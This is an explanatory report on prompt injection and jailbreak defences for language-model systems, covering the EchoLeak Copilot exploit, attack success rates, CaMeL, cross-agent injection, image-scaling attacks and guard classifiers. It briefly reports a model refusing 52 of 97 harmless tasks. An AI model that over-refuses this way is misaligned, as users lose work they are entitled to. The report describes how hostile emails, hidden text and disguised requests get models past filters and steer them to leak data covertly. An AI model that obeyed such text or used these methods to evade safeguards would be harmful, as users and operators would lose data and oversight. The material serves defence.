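An attacker's knowledge varies independently of entry point and position. Suppose a company runs its assistant on a freely available model. An outside author who has never used the assistant can download the model's weights and use them to compute an attack, while a customer who chats with it every day may see only its answers. An insider may be able to edit every company document yet know nothing about machine learning.

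The usual division into direct and indirect prompt injection mixes attacker position with entry point. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that some earlier work separates the two by whether the attacker is the system's user or an author of outside data. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes OpenAI's definitions, in which a direct injection is a user's attempt to override instructions and an indirect one arrives in material supplied through a tool. An injection in text the user pastes fits neither category, because it arrives in the user's own prompt but the user is the victim. Stricter rules for tool outputs would not apply to pasted text, but an operator could have the interface label it as outside content.

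### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, discovered it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft deployed a complete fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

The attacker in this case is an outsider who cannot use the company's Copilot and has no accomplice inside. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and follows the email's instructions. Its answer makes the employee's software automatically send confidential information to an outside server. The employee does not have to open the email or click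 on anything.

The attack got past three safeguards in turn, which were a classifier that looks for injected instructions, a filter that removes outside links from answers, and a restriction on which websites the interface may contact. The email got past the classifier partly because it read like a request to a person rather than a machine. It also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee had no way of knowing where the answer had come from.

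Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10 in its entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, which Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces. The accompanying codes indicate that an attacker needs no access rights and no action by the user. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) marks the flaw as existing only in a hosted service, so customers could not repair Copilot themselves and did not need to install Microsoft's fix.

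Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from an AI product in service. They report that Microsoft had no evidence of anyone exploiting it outside the research. EchoLeak is good evidence that a single email could get through several layers of protection in a widely used product, but it does not show how many attackers were trying this.

Blocking the user's account would have punished the victim, as with the manipulated calendar entry that Gemini processed. Microsoft could have blocked the sender's address, but the attacker could have sent the next email from a new one. An attacker with a separate Copilot subscription could also have tested the attack there first, without the target company seeing any of the failed attempts.

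### How often indirect injections succeed

Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition to attack current AI agents, which the security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes and AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

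Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which action they had to trigger. A stranger writing an email would know much less. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. However, the rates also average over many weak attempts. After seeing how the agent had responded, participants asked for a verdict on only a quarter of their attempts. Counting only those attempts, the overall success rate rises from 3.2 to 12.8 percent.

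Attacks succeed more often against the same model when a test uses only strong ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which a single very strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, about nine times the rate in the competition. Under these conditions, an average attacker would achieve a rate closer to the competition's, and an expert would achieve one closer to the benchmark's.

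Developers now publish such rates in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The table combines figures from these documents and from OpenAI's August 2026 update, as reported by TechRepublic, The Decoder and VentureBeat. It includes the figures in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Success rate | Reported by |
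|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| The same | 10 | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| The same | 100 | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
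| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, no added safeguards | 1 | 7.03% | VentureBeat |
| The same, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, general Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, general Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect tests | 1 | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

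1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 4.7 percent, this gives 38 percent for 10 attempts and 99 percent for 100. The measured rates for Opus 4.5 were 33.6 and 63 percent. The gap at 100 suggests the attempts were far from independent, probably because attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. An operator therefore can't calculate the risk from a single-attempt rate and also needs rates measured over repeated attempts.

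The entry point and the agent's task matter at least as much as the model. Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a coding environment but was vulnerable when it controlled a screen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks and 3.77 percent of indirect ones, though the two sets may differ in strength. Similarly, Opus 4.8 had a higher attack success rate than Opus 4.6 in coding, but that does not make it the weaker model if it faced a better attacker.

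In some tests, no attack succeeds. The Decoder reports that none succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. When *n* independent trials produce no success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. For 129 scenarios this is 2.3 percent. Willison (2026), a software developer, discusses an email assistant running on Opus 4.6 that had resisted 6,000 attempts. The same rule gives an upper limit of 0.05 percent. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 39 percent chance of at least one success. Willison agrees that developers have made these attacks much harder, but still advises against using a system in which one injection could cause irreversible damage.

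Real attackers also don't repeat what has already failed, so even this calculation may overstate how secure the defender is. Gray Swan now repeats its competition with new scenarios, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists four rounds between April and August 2026.

### Accounts, bans and rate limits

A user has to attack a system through the system itself, so an operator that requires accounts can tie each request to a person, limit how many requests that person makes and close the account after repeated attacks. At one query a minute, the 10,000 queries in OWASP's example would take one account about 167 hours. An attacker with 100 accounts could send them in 100 minutes, so OWASP also suggests an overall limit for all users and measures that make extra accounts harder to open.

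These limits protect language models less than they protected the classifiers of the 2010s. OWASP estimates that a prompt injection may need only dozens or hundreds of queries instead of thousands, and a ready-made one may work on the first attempt. At one query a minute, a hundred queries take less than two hours. A transfer attack may need no earlier queries to the target.

An outside author sends no queries to the system, so the operator has none to count. A single request from a legitimate user is enough to trigger the attack. The author can still make many attempts by targeting many victims. If someone sends one email to each of 1,000 employees, and their assistants fail 0.5 percent of the time, about five attacks can be expected to succeed. Each assistant processes only one malicious email, so a limit on each account would never take effect. The 0.5 percent comes from participants who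 could read the conversation in advance, so a real sender would probably succeed less often, but sending more emails costs almost nothing.

Accounts also help against insiders, though mainly after an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a company can presumably find out which employee planted an instruction in its internal documents, which may deter people from trying. OWASP recommends that agents cryptographically sign their messages, including the sender, recipient and time, so that the receiving agent can detect messages that someone on the communication path has forged, altered or repeated. But a signature confirms only where a message came from. If an agent has followed an instruction on a web page, its next message will carry a valid signature and may still do harm.

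The best time to check suppliers is when something changes. OWASP advises operators to re-establish trust after another agent's model or capabilities change. The same approach would suit tool descriptions. The operator would review the text before installing a tool, and the software would reject any new version until someone had reviewed it too.

### Marking, access rights and confirmation

Operators cannot ban most outside authors, so they have to limit what outside content can do. The simplest measure is to mark that content, as BSI suggests. *AgentSys* (2026) tested one marking method on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as email and banking while some of the content contains planted instructions. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Attacks succeeded 30.7 percent of the time without a defence and 35.2 percent of the time with marking. Repeating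 the user's task after the outside content reduced the rate to 14.7 percent. Newer models trained not to follow instructions in marked content may do better.

Restricting access rights limits the damage even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. In May 2026, BSI and its French counterpart ANSSI published *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, which recommends limiting what these systems can access and keeping critical decisions under human supervision. EchoLeak was so serious partly because Copilot could read everything the employee could. An assistant with access to only one project's folder can leak at most that folder, and an agent that only sorts mail doesn't need permission to send any. The disadvantage is that these limits take away the ability to search everything at once, which is why people want assistants.

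Asking the user to confirm actions is a useful safeguard only if the request comes before the action and shows the action itself. In one scenario from the competition, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted instruction makes the assistant mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

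Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that such confirmations are easy for someone checking an outgoing email at a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant. Most people would not understand the system commands that a file-management agent asks them to approve. Exempting emails within the company is risky even though they can't leak data to outsiders, because an attacker may want a colleague to receive one, for instance a request to approve a security-sensitive step.

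The software also has to carry out the action that the user approved. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) ties each approval to one exact request, including the recipient, the content and the session. A separate program outside the model's control compares the request with the approval before acting. If the recipient has changed, the program refuses. The model also receives reference numbers and short summaries instead of the confidential documents, so it has less to leak.

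In Ma and Schmid's own test on AgentDojo, also with GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the attack success rate from 31.5 to 0.6 percent. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 70.1 to 60.8 percent. The system does not protect against actions that the rules permit but that are wrong for the user.

### Separation by design

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that language models will remain vulnerable and ask how to build a safe system around one. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must be unable to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six design patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

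| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The wrong choice from the approved list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its steps before it reads outside content | Changes to what the steps handle, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
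| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without seeing outside content, while another reads the content but has no tools | False or manipulated text from the second model |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program for the task before outside content comes in | Changes to the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | An attack through the retrieved results |

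Most of these patterns defend against attacks by outside authors, but context minimisation mainly defends against attacks by users. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to grant a large discount. The software turns the request into a database search and then deletes the request, so the model that writes the answer never receives the instruction.

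CaMeL, a system published in 2025, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The planning model receives only this request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, has a second model format the entries, and emails the result to the boss. Ordinary software then runs the program. If a stranger's calendar invitation contains an instruction to send the schedule to another address, the second model may well follow it, but that model has no tools, and the program contains no step for another email.

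The invitation could still change the text that the boss receives. To limit such attacks, CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against the operator's rules whenever the program uses a tool. A rule might allow private data to go only to people who already have permission to read it. In EchoLeak, Copilot's task was to find information and write an answer, so a fixed plan would have allowed the same steps. A second model that received both the malicious email and the confidential files could still have combined them in a harmful answer, and only a rule about where the data may go would have stopped the leak.

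### What separation costs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss the disadvantages of each pattern but don't measure them. The main disadvantage is that an agent with a fixed plan can't respond freely to what it finds. For example, an agent that answers questions from a database can't search again if its first results are insufficient.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on 112 professional tasks that several agents carry out together. Using CaMeL in every agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These tests used CaMeL without any rules about where data may go, and adding strict rules would probably lower completion further.

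*AgentSys* reports a much larger loss on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 30.0 percent of the ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5 percent without a defence. The weaker model probably accounts for part of the difference, since it must write a correct program before it receives any data. The set-up may also matter. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL needs a description of each tool's output format, which AgentDojo doesn't supply by default.

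The security an operator gains in return is harder to measure. In a version of AgentDojo for several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each model. Without CaMeL, 36.1 percent succeeded against GPT-4.1 but none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from this test that CaMeL would make GPT-5.5 somewhat less useful without making it more secure, because the benchmark's attacks may be weaker than those of someone who adapts to the model. CaMeL's guarantee does not depend on which attacks a tester tried, so it is most valuable where a single successful attack would be very harmful.

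A cautious model can also refuse harmless tasks. Fable 5 refused 52 of the benchmark's 97 ordinary tasks, although none contained an attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the test environment with prompt injection. If so, it might refuse less often in real use.

### Injections that pass between agents

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents separately with CaMeL: one searched a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and a coordinator assigned work to both. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address as well. Neither the database agent nor the coordinator changed its plan, but the coordinator included the summary, with the planted instruction in it, in its request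 to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that request as its user's words and added the extra email to its plan.

The text's entry point changed from tool output at the first agent, which CaMeL treats as untrusted, to a user prompt at the last, which it treats as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this weakness affects practically any hierarchy of agents that communicate in ordinary language, as long as at least one of their tools returns untrusted data. In their benchmark, attacks on individually protected agents succeeded only 0.2 percent of the time, but every successful attack used this route.

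The proposed remedy divides each request between agents into instructions and data. The software rejects the instructions if any of their text depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. With this change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded. The completion rate on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. The scheme works only if every agent in the chain keeps instructions and data separate, which an operator cannot enforce when another company runs one of the agents.

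## The component under attack as systems gained filters, 2017 to 2026

In a spam filter of the 2000s, only the classifier judged a message, so if spam got through, the classifier had failed. Around 2017, after several years of mostly failed attempts to make image classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, some researchers added a detector instead. A detector only has to identify that an image has been altered, not what it shows, so that the system can reject it. But if an altered image still got through, the wrong label alone no longer showed which part of the system had failed or who should fix it.

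A language-model system has more parts, and different people control them.

| Component | What failure looks like | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessor | The model responds correctly to something other than what the user saw or sent | The operator, or the supplier of the software |
| Tokeniser | A filter misses a word that the main model understands | The model's developer |
| Input filter | A forbidden request reaches the main model | Whoever trains the filter, though the operator can often make it stricter |
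| Main model | The model receives a forbidden request or a planted instruction and acts on it | The model's developer, through further training |
| Output filter | The filter checks a forbidden answer and lets it through | Whoever trains the filter, though the operator can often make it stricter |

A forbidden answer usually reaches the user only after several of these parts have failed. To find out which, the operator needs a record of what each part received and returned. Suppose someone sends a forbidden request as writing in a photograph, and the input filter reads only text. The record will show that the filter received an empty message. Retraining the filter on more forbidden requests would not stop this attack, because the filter never received the request.

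### When the preprocessor is at fault

Many image models accept pictures of only one size. VGG19, a widely used image classifier, takes 224 by 224 pixels, so other software has to shrink larger pictures first. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues showed that an attacker can make a picture that turns into a different one when software shrinks it. For example, a person looking at the full-size picture could see a cat while the model receives a picture of a dog.

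Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the cause to the way common scaling algorithms work. Many of them calculate each pixel of the small picture from only a few pixels of the large one and ignore the rest. If each side of the large picture is β times as long as that of the small one, and the algorithm looks at a window σ pixels wide, the share of the original pixels that affect the result is at most

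(σ / β)²

For a picture of 896 by 896 pixels, β is 4. The simplest algorithm has a window of one pixel, so only one pixel in 16 affects the result. An attacker who changes those pixels controls everything the model receives, but a person still sees the original picture because the other 15 are unchanged. Larger pictures help the attacker because the share of pixels that matter falls with the square of β. In a study with 36 people, participants missed most of the attack images for two of the three software libraries tested once β was above 5. Most algorithms in the third library, Pillow, widen their window for larger pictures, and participants always spotted the hidden picture when the attack was built for two of these algorithms.

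The model works correctly in such a case, since it labels a picture of a dog as a dog. Adversarial training would not help, because the shrunken picture can be an ordinary image of the wrong thing. The attacker needs to know only the scaling algorithm and the size of the shrunken picture, not anything about the model.

One repair is to use area scaling, an algorithm that averages all the pixels in each block, so changing one pixel in 16 from black to white moves the average by only about 16 of 255 brightness levels. Faint traces of the attack can remain, and in tests these sometimes caused the classifier to give a wrong answer, though not the one the attacker wanted. Quiring and colleagues therefore developed a second repair, in which software first replaces each pixel that the scaling algorithm will use with the median of its neighbours. To control the median, an attacker would have to change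 about half of the neighbours, which people would notice. They report that this repair also withstood attackers who knew about it, though it slowed processing.

They were optimistic that researchers could repair other kinds of preprocessing too, because a scaling algorithm, unlike a large neural network, is simple enough to analyse completely. So it makes sense to find out which part failed before buying a more robust model. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, by Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), adds that software can reliably detect scaling attacks that replace the whole picture, even when the attacker adapts to the detector.

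The problem returned with AI assistants. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes attacks on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. Each attack used a large picture containing instructions that users couldn't see but that became readable when the system shrank the picture. One product kept showing the user the large picture while the model received the small one. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of scaling them, and showing users a preview of whatever the model receives. It advises against looking for the least vulnerable algorithm, which seems to conflict with the case for area scaling. The two recommendations suit different people, because an operator who runs the scaling code can replace it, but a customer of a hosted assistant usually can't and depends on the supplier.

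Text goes through preprocessing as well. Software that extracts text from a PDF may drop a passage, repeat it or put it in the wrong order, and the model then accurately summarizes text that differs from the original document. The operator can fix this by changing the extraction software, and can also make sure that the filter receives everything the main model receives, including pictures.

Tokenisers are harder to repair. In a conference talk on scaling attacks, Quiring (2023) listed tokenisation among the preprocessing steps that give attackers a new target. A tokeniser keeps common words whole and splits rare or misspelt ones into shorter pieces. A filter and a main model from different developers may split the same word differently. If the filter has learned to react to the whole word, a misspelling that splits it may get past, while the larger main model still interprets the word correctly.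 The operator can't simply install a better tokeniser, because the model's weights are fitted to the pieces it had in training. Correcting the spelling before the filter reads the text may help, but a lasting repair has to come from the filter's developer, who can train the filter on words split in many ways.

### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows about them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten altered-image detectors that other researchers had proposed in seven recent papers. They gave the attacker three levels of knowledge. At the lowest, the attacker fools the classifier without knowing that there is a detector. At the middle level, the attacker knows the type of detector and how its developers trained it, but doesn't have the trained detector. At the highest, the attacker knows the detector completely.

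Six of the ten did much worse than their developers had believed, even at the lowest level, where Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the developers had. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five gave no extra protection and three gave a little. The other two were useful only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

One of the ten was a second neural network, trained to tell altered digits from unaltered ones. It caught 98 percent of the altered digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who did know treated the classifier and the detector as a single system and searched for a change that fooled both. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the altered image that minimises

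(size of the change) + *c* × (classifier's penalty + detector's penalty)

where the first penalty falls to zero once the classifier gives the wrong label, the second falls to zero once the detector accepts the image, and *c* sets how much the two count. This attack succeeded every time, and the average change grew only from 2.05 to 2.31. The detector had added one more condition to the attacker's search, and it turned out to be an easy one to meet. On small colour photographs the detector was a poor choice even against an unaware attacker, because catching 70 percent of the altered ones meant rejecting 40 percent of the ordinary ones.

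Another detector relied on the assumption that altered images look unusual in the classifier's later layers. But on colour photographs, the altered image looked more typical than the original in 80 percent of cases.

The most successful detector made random changes inside the network and rejected images whose label kept varying. The first attack designed to evade it failed, and the detector still caught 60 percent of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner found that their formula for the attack was badly scaled, rewrote it, and succeeded 98 percent of the time. A less persistent tester would have stopped after the first attempt and reported a fairly good defence. On colour photographs, the attacker needed changes about five times as large as before, but people still could not see them.

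How much an adaptive attack reveals about a defense depends on the effort put into the attack. Carlini and Wagner advised developers to test against the strongest known attacks, to show that an attacker with full knowledge of the detector fails, and to publish their code. The developers of seven of the ten detectors had not published theirs. Carlini and Wagner also wanted to know how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary inputs, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

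### Why detection is not much easier

Many researchers had turned to detectors because detecting an altered input seemed easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two tasks differ little in difficulty.

The proof concerns a detector, meaning a classifier that can also reject an input. A detector is robust at distance ε for an image if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε. Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at distance ε/2.

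Suppose an attacker has moved an image *x* by at most ε/2, producing *x̂*. The new classifier gives *x̂* to the detector. If the detector accepts it, its label must be correct, because *x̂* lies well within ε of the original. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts. There must be at least one, because the original lies in that range and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image *x′*, but that image can't be far from the original:

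distance(*x*, *x′*) ≤ distance(*x*, *x̂*) + distance(*x̂*, *x′*) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector accepts *x′* and is robust up to ε, so its label for *x′* must be correct. The new classifier returns that label.

This classifier is impractical because its search would take far too long, but Tramèr offers it as a check on other people's claims. As far as anyone knows, extra computing time when a model is in use doesn't make it more robust. Robustness seems to be limited mainly by a lack of training data, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. A claim about a detector at distance ε should therefore be about as surprising as the same claim about a classifier at ε/2, where past results are much better known.

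Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One detector's developers claimed it was robust on 75 percent of small photographs for changes up to 2.9, which implies a classifier that achieves 75 percent at half that distance, 1.45. The best existing classifier achieved 30 percent at 1.45. The developers had probably tested their detector with too weak an attack, rather than made a major breakthrough without reporting it, because most of the 14 detectors had faced only fixed attacks and other researchers later broke several of them. Where developers had proved their figures mathematically, detectors and classifiers matched. A certified classifier reached 39 percent at 4/255 of the brightness range, and a certified detector reached 37 percent at twice that distance, 8/255.

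The theorem doesn't show that filters for language models must fail, because Tramèr's detectors look for signs of tampering, while a guard model has to recognise forbidden content, including undisguised requests. The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the inequality above. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjoining pixels changed, does not obey it.

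For text, the number of changed characters is a distance in the mathematical sense. A filter that handled every version of a message with up to ten changed characters would therefore imply the existence of a classifier, though a slow one, that handled up to five. Counting changed characters may be a fair way to test defences against misspellings, but it has little bearing on a jailbreak that rewrites the whole request. Two messages can differ in hundreds of characters and ask for the same thing, while adding "not" can reverse a message's meaning.

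The suspicion applies to filters more clearly than the proof does. If developers can't train a large model to recognise every disguised request, they need good evidence before claiming that a small filter can. But a filter's task is easier in one respect, because it can cover one narrow subject and refuse anything doubtful. How well that works depends on how many harmless requests the operator is willing to refuse.

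### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence in favour of guard models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one language model checks the main model's input and another checks its output. These classifiers block content according to a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. Another model uses the list to write harmless and harmful training examples, which software then translates, paraphrases and combines with known jailbreak techniques. When a new danger appears, the developer can revise the list and train new classifiers without changing the main model. The output classifier scores the text so far after every token, so it can stop the answer partway through.

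Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. An estimated 183 took an active part and spent more than 3,000 hours in total. None submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

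A later version was practical to use. In automated tests with jailbreak techniques absent from its training, it cut the success rate from 86 percent to under 5 percent. It refused an extra 0.38 percent of real conversations, about 19 in the sample of 5,000, and needed 23.7 percent more computation. The people who spent 3,000 hours attacking the prototype never attacked this version, so those hours and these figures describe different systems.

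One participant seemed to have answered all ten questions, but the fault was in the software surrounding the two classifiers. It sent up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Testing the classifiers alone would have missed this.

### Filters that each read half of the exchange

The 2025 design could fail even when each classifier was right about the text it checked, because the input classifier checked the request without the answer and the output classifier checked the answer without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered pieces of a request through a long harmless text, so that the input classifier did not flag it. Others had the model answer in innocent-sounding substitute words, which only someone who had read the request could interpret.

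Such disguises can also make the main model's answers less useful to the attacker, because the model must work through the disguise too. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2 percent of a set of difficult science questions when they were asked plainly, but 32.3 and 49 percent when they were disguised in two such ways. The gap between the two lower figures worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that a better disguise might reduce accuracy very little.

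They replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the request together with the answer as the model writes it. This cost 50 percent more to run. To save money, they had a cheaper classifier check exchanges first and pass only those it flagged to the expensive one. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the main model's activations, which are numbers the model already calculates as it writes. The probe costs almost nothing to run and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage.

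The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
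| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large and hard to dispute. The evidence for better protection is weaker because it rests on very few jailbreaks. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable, testers would still find one or none of the 14 jailbreaks in the last system about 15 percent of the time. The rewards, some of the questions and the guarded models also changed between tests. The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 2025 system's 0.38 percent, but the 2025 system had a different constitution. Their own rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073 percent.

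All of these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own product, and they cover a few subjects on which a company can be strict. A guard model for weapons would not block an instruction to praise a gaming app. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences they tested. Anthropic's tests were more demanding than most, since people with a financial incentive spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. But experts outside the reward programme did find such jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools. These results suggest that good guard models make universal jailbreaks harder to find.

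Not every operator can copy this design. Anyone can place a separate classifier around a hosted model, but a probe requires access to the main model's activations, which only the developer has unless the weights are public.

### When filters miss the same attacks

Whether a second filter helps depends first on how the two are connected. Suppose each misses 5 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless messages. If either filter can block a message, an attack has to get past both. As with a filter and a human reviewer, the miss rates multiply if the errors are independent, so only 0.25 percent of attacks succeed, while the false alarms roughly add up to 0.2 percent. If the second filter checks only what the first has flagged, an attack succeeds when it gets past either one:

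1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975

or 9.75 percent. Now the false alarms almost disappear, but the system misses nearly twice as many attacks as a single filter would. The developer of a two-stage system therefore has to make the first stage very suspicious, which is affordable because a false alarm there costs only a second check. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage of their two-stage classifier to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and about 10 percent of all traffic went on to the second.

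When the errors are not independent, the rule is

share that gets past both = (first filter's miss rate) × (second filter's miss rate on attacks that the first has missed)

If the second filter misses 60 percent of the attacks that got past the first, then 0.05 × 0.6, or 3 percent, of attacks get past both, 12 times the figure for independent filters. Two filters trained on similar examples may well behave like this, because a disguise missing from one training set is probably missing from the other. Transfer attacks on image classifiers work for a related reason.

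Sharma and colleagues report success rates for a sample of the prompts that people had written against their prototype. With only the main model's safety training, about 14 percent of the prompts succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5 percent. The second factor for the prototype is therefore about a quarter, the share of successful attacks getting past the input classifier that the output classifier also missed. The output classifier is a useful second layer, but without its miss rate on all the attacks, nobody can tell how strongly the two classifiers' failures are correlated.

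Cunningham and colleagues compared how different classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts, using about 7,000 recorded exchanges. The rankings of two separate classifiers of different sizes were more alike than those of the probe and the larger classifier, although all three were trained on much the same material. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier took less computation than averaging those of the two separate classifiers, and stopped more attacks. The probe uses the main model's activations while the separate classifiers use the text, which probably explains why the probe ranked attempts differently and added more protection. A second filter that receives different information may therefore be more useful than a larger one that receives the same text.

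But these were old attacks, written by people who had not tried to fool that combination. Someone who knows both filters will search for inputs that both miss, as Carlini and Wagner did with classifiers and detectors. Low agreement between the filters on past attacks makes such inputs rarer, but the attacker needs only one that works. A limit on what an agent's tools may do, by contrast, does not depend on interpreting the text, so no wording can bypass it.

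An operator can test for shared failures by running the same attacks through each filter and counting the ones both miss. If each filter misses 50 of 1,000 attacks and their failures are independent, both should miss the same two or three. If both miss the same 30, the second filter mostly duplicates the first, and the operator should replace it with one that checks something else before adding a third. The operator then has to repeat the test with attacks written against the new pair.

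## The combined classification and the choice of defences, 2025 and 2026

An operator who drops a redundant filter can choose from many other measures, and BSI wrote its November 2025 guide to help with that choice. According to Deutscher Präventionstag, BSI took the measures from a wide range of public documents, and the guide's main contribution is how it selects, distinguishes and combines them. BSI also checked that existing tools or software libraries include these measures, so a company doesn't have to develop them from scratch.

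### What the guide contains

The guide describes an attack by its objective as well as by the parameters behind the five axes. Hussain lists the coherent and incoherent mechanisms and four of the guide's entry points: the user prompt, user data, logs, and databases the system can access. A log is a record that software keeps of events such as failed logins, and outsiders can often write to it indirectly. If someone types an instruction into a website's username field, the log may store it, and an assistant that later summarises the log for an administrator will read it.

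BSI calls hiding an attack "attack steganography". Hussain's examples are an invisible font colour, placement in metadata or logs, and archive formats such as ZIP. These methods hide the text from different readers. A reviewer can't see white letters even when looking at the page, and few reviewers look at metadata, such as a PDF's keywords. An archive can also hide its contents from a filter that doesn't unpack it. A defender therefore needs to record whom or what the text was hidden from, as well as the fact that it was hidden. Plain text that nobody reads, like the planted sentence in the gaming app's datasheet, isn't hidden in this sense, although it gets past people just as well.

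BSI sorts the countermeasures into four levels, which Hussain summarises as follows.

| Level | Measures |
|---|---|
| System and language model | Filters before and after the model; structured prompts or markers that separate instructions from data; further training of the model |
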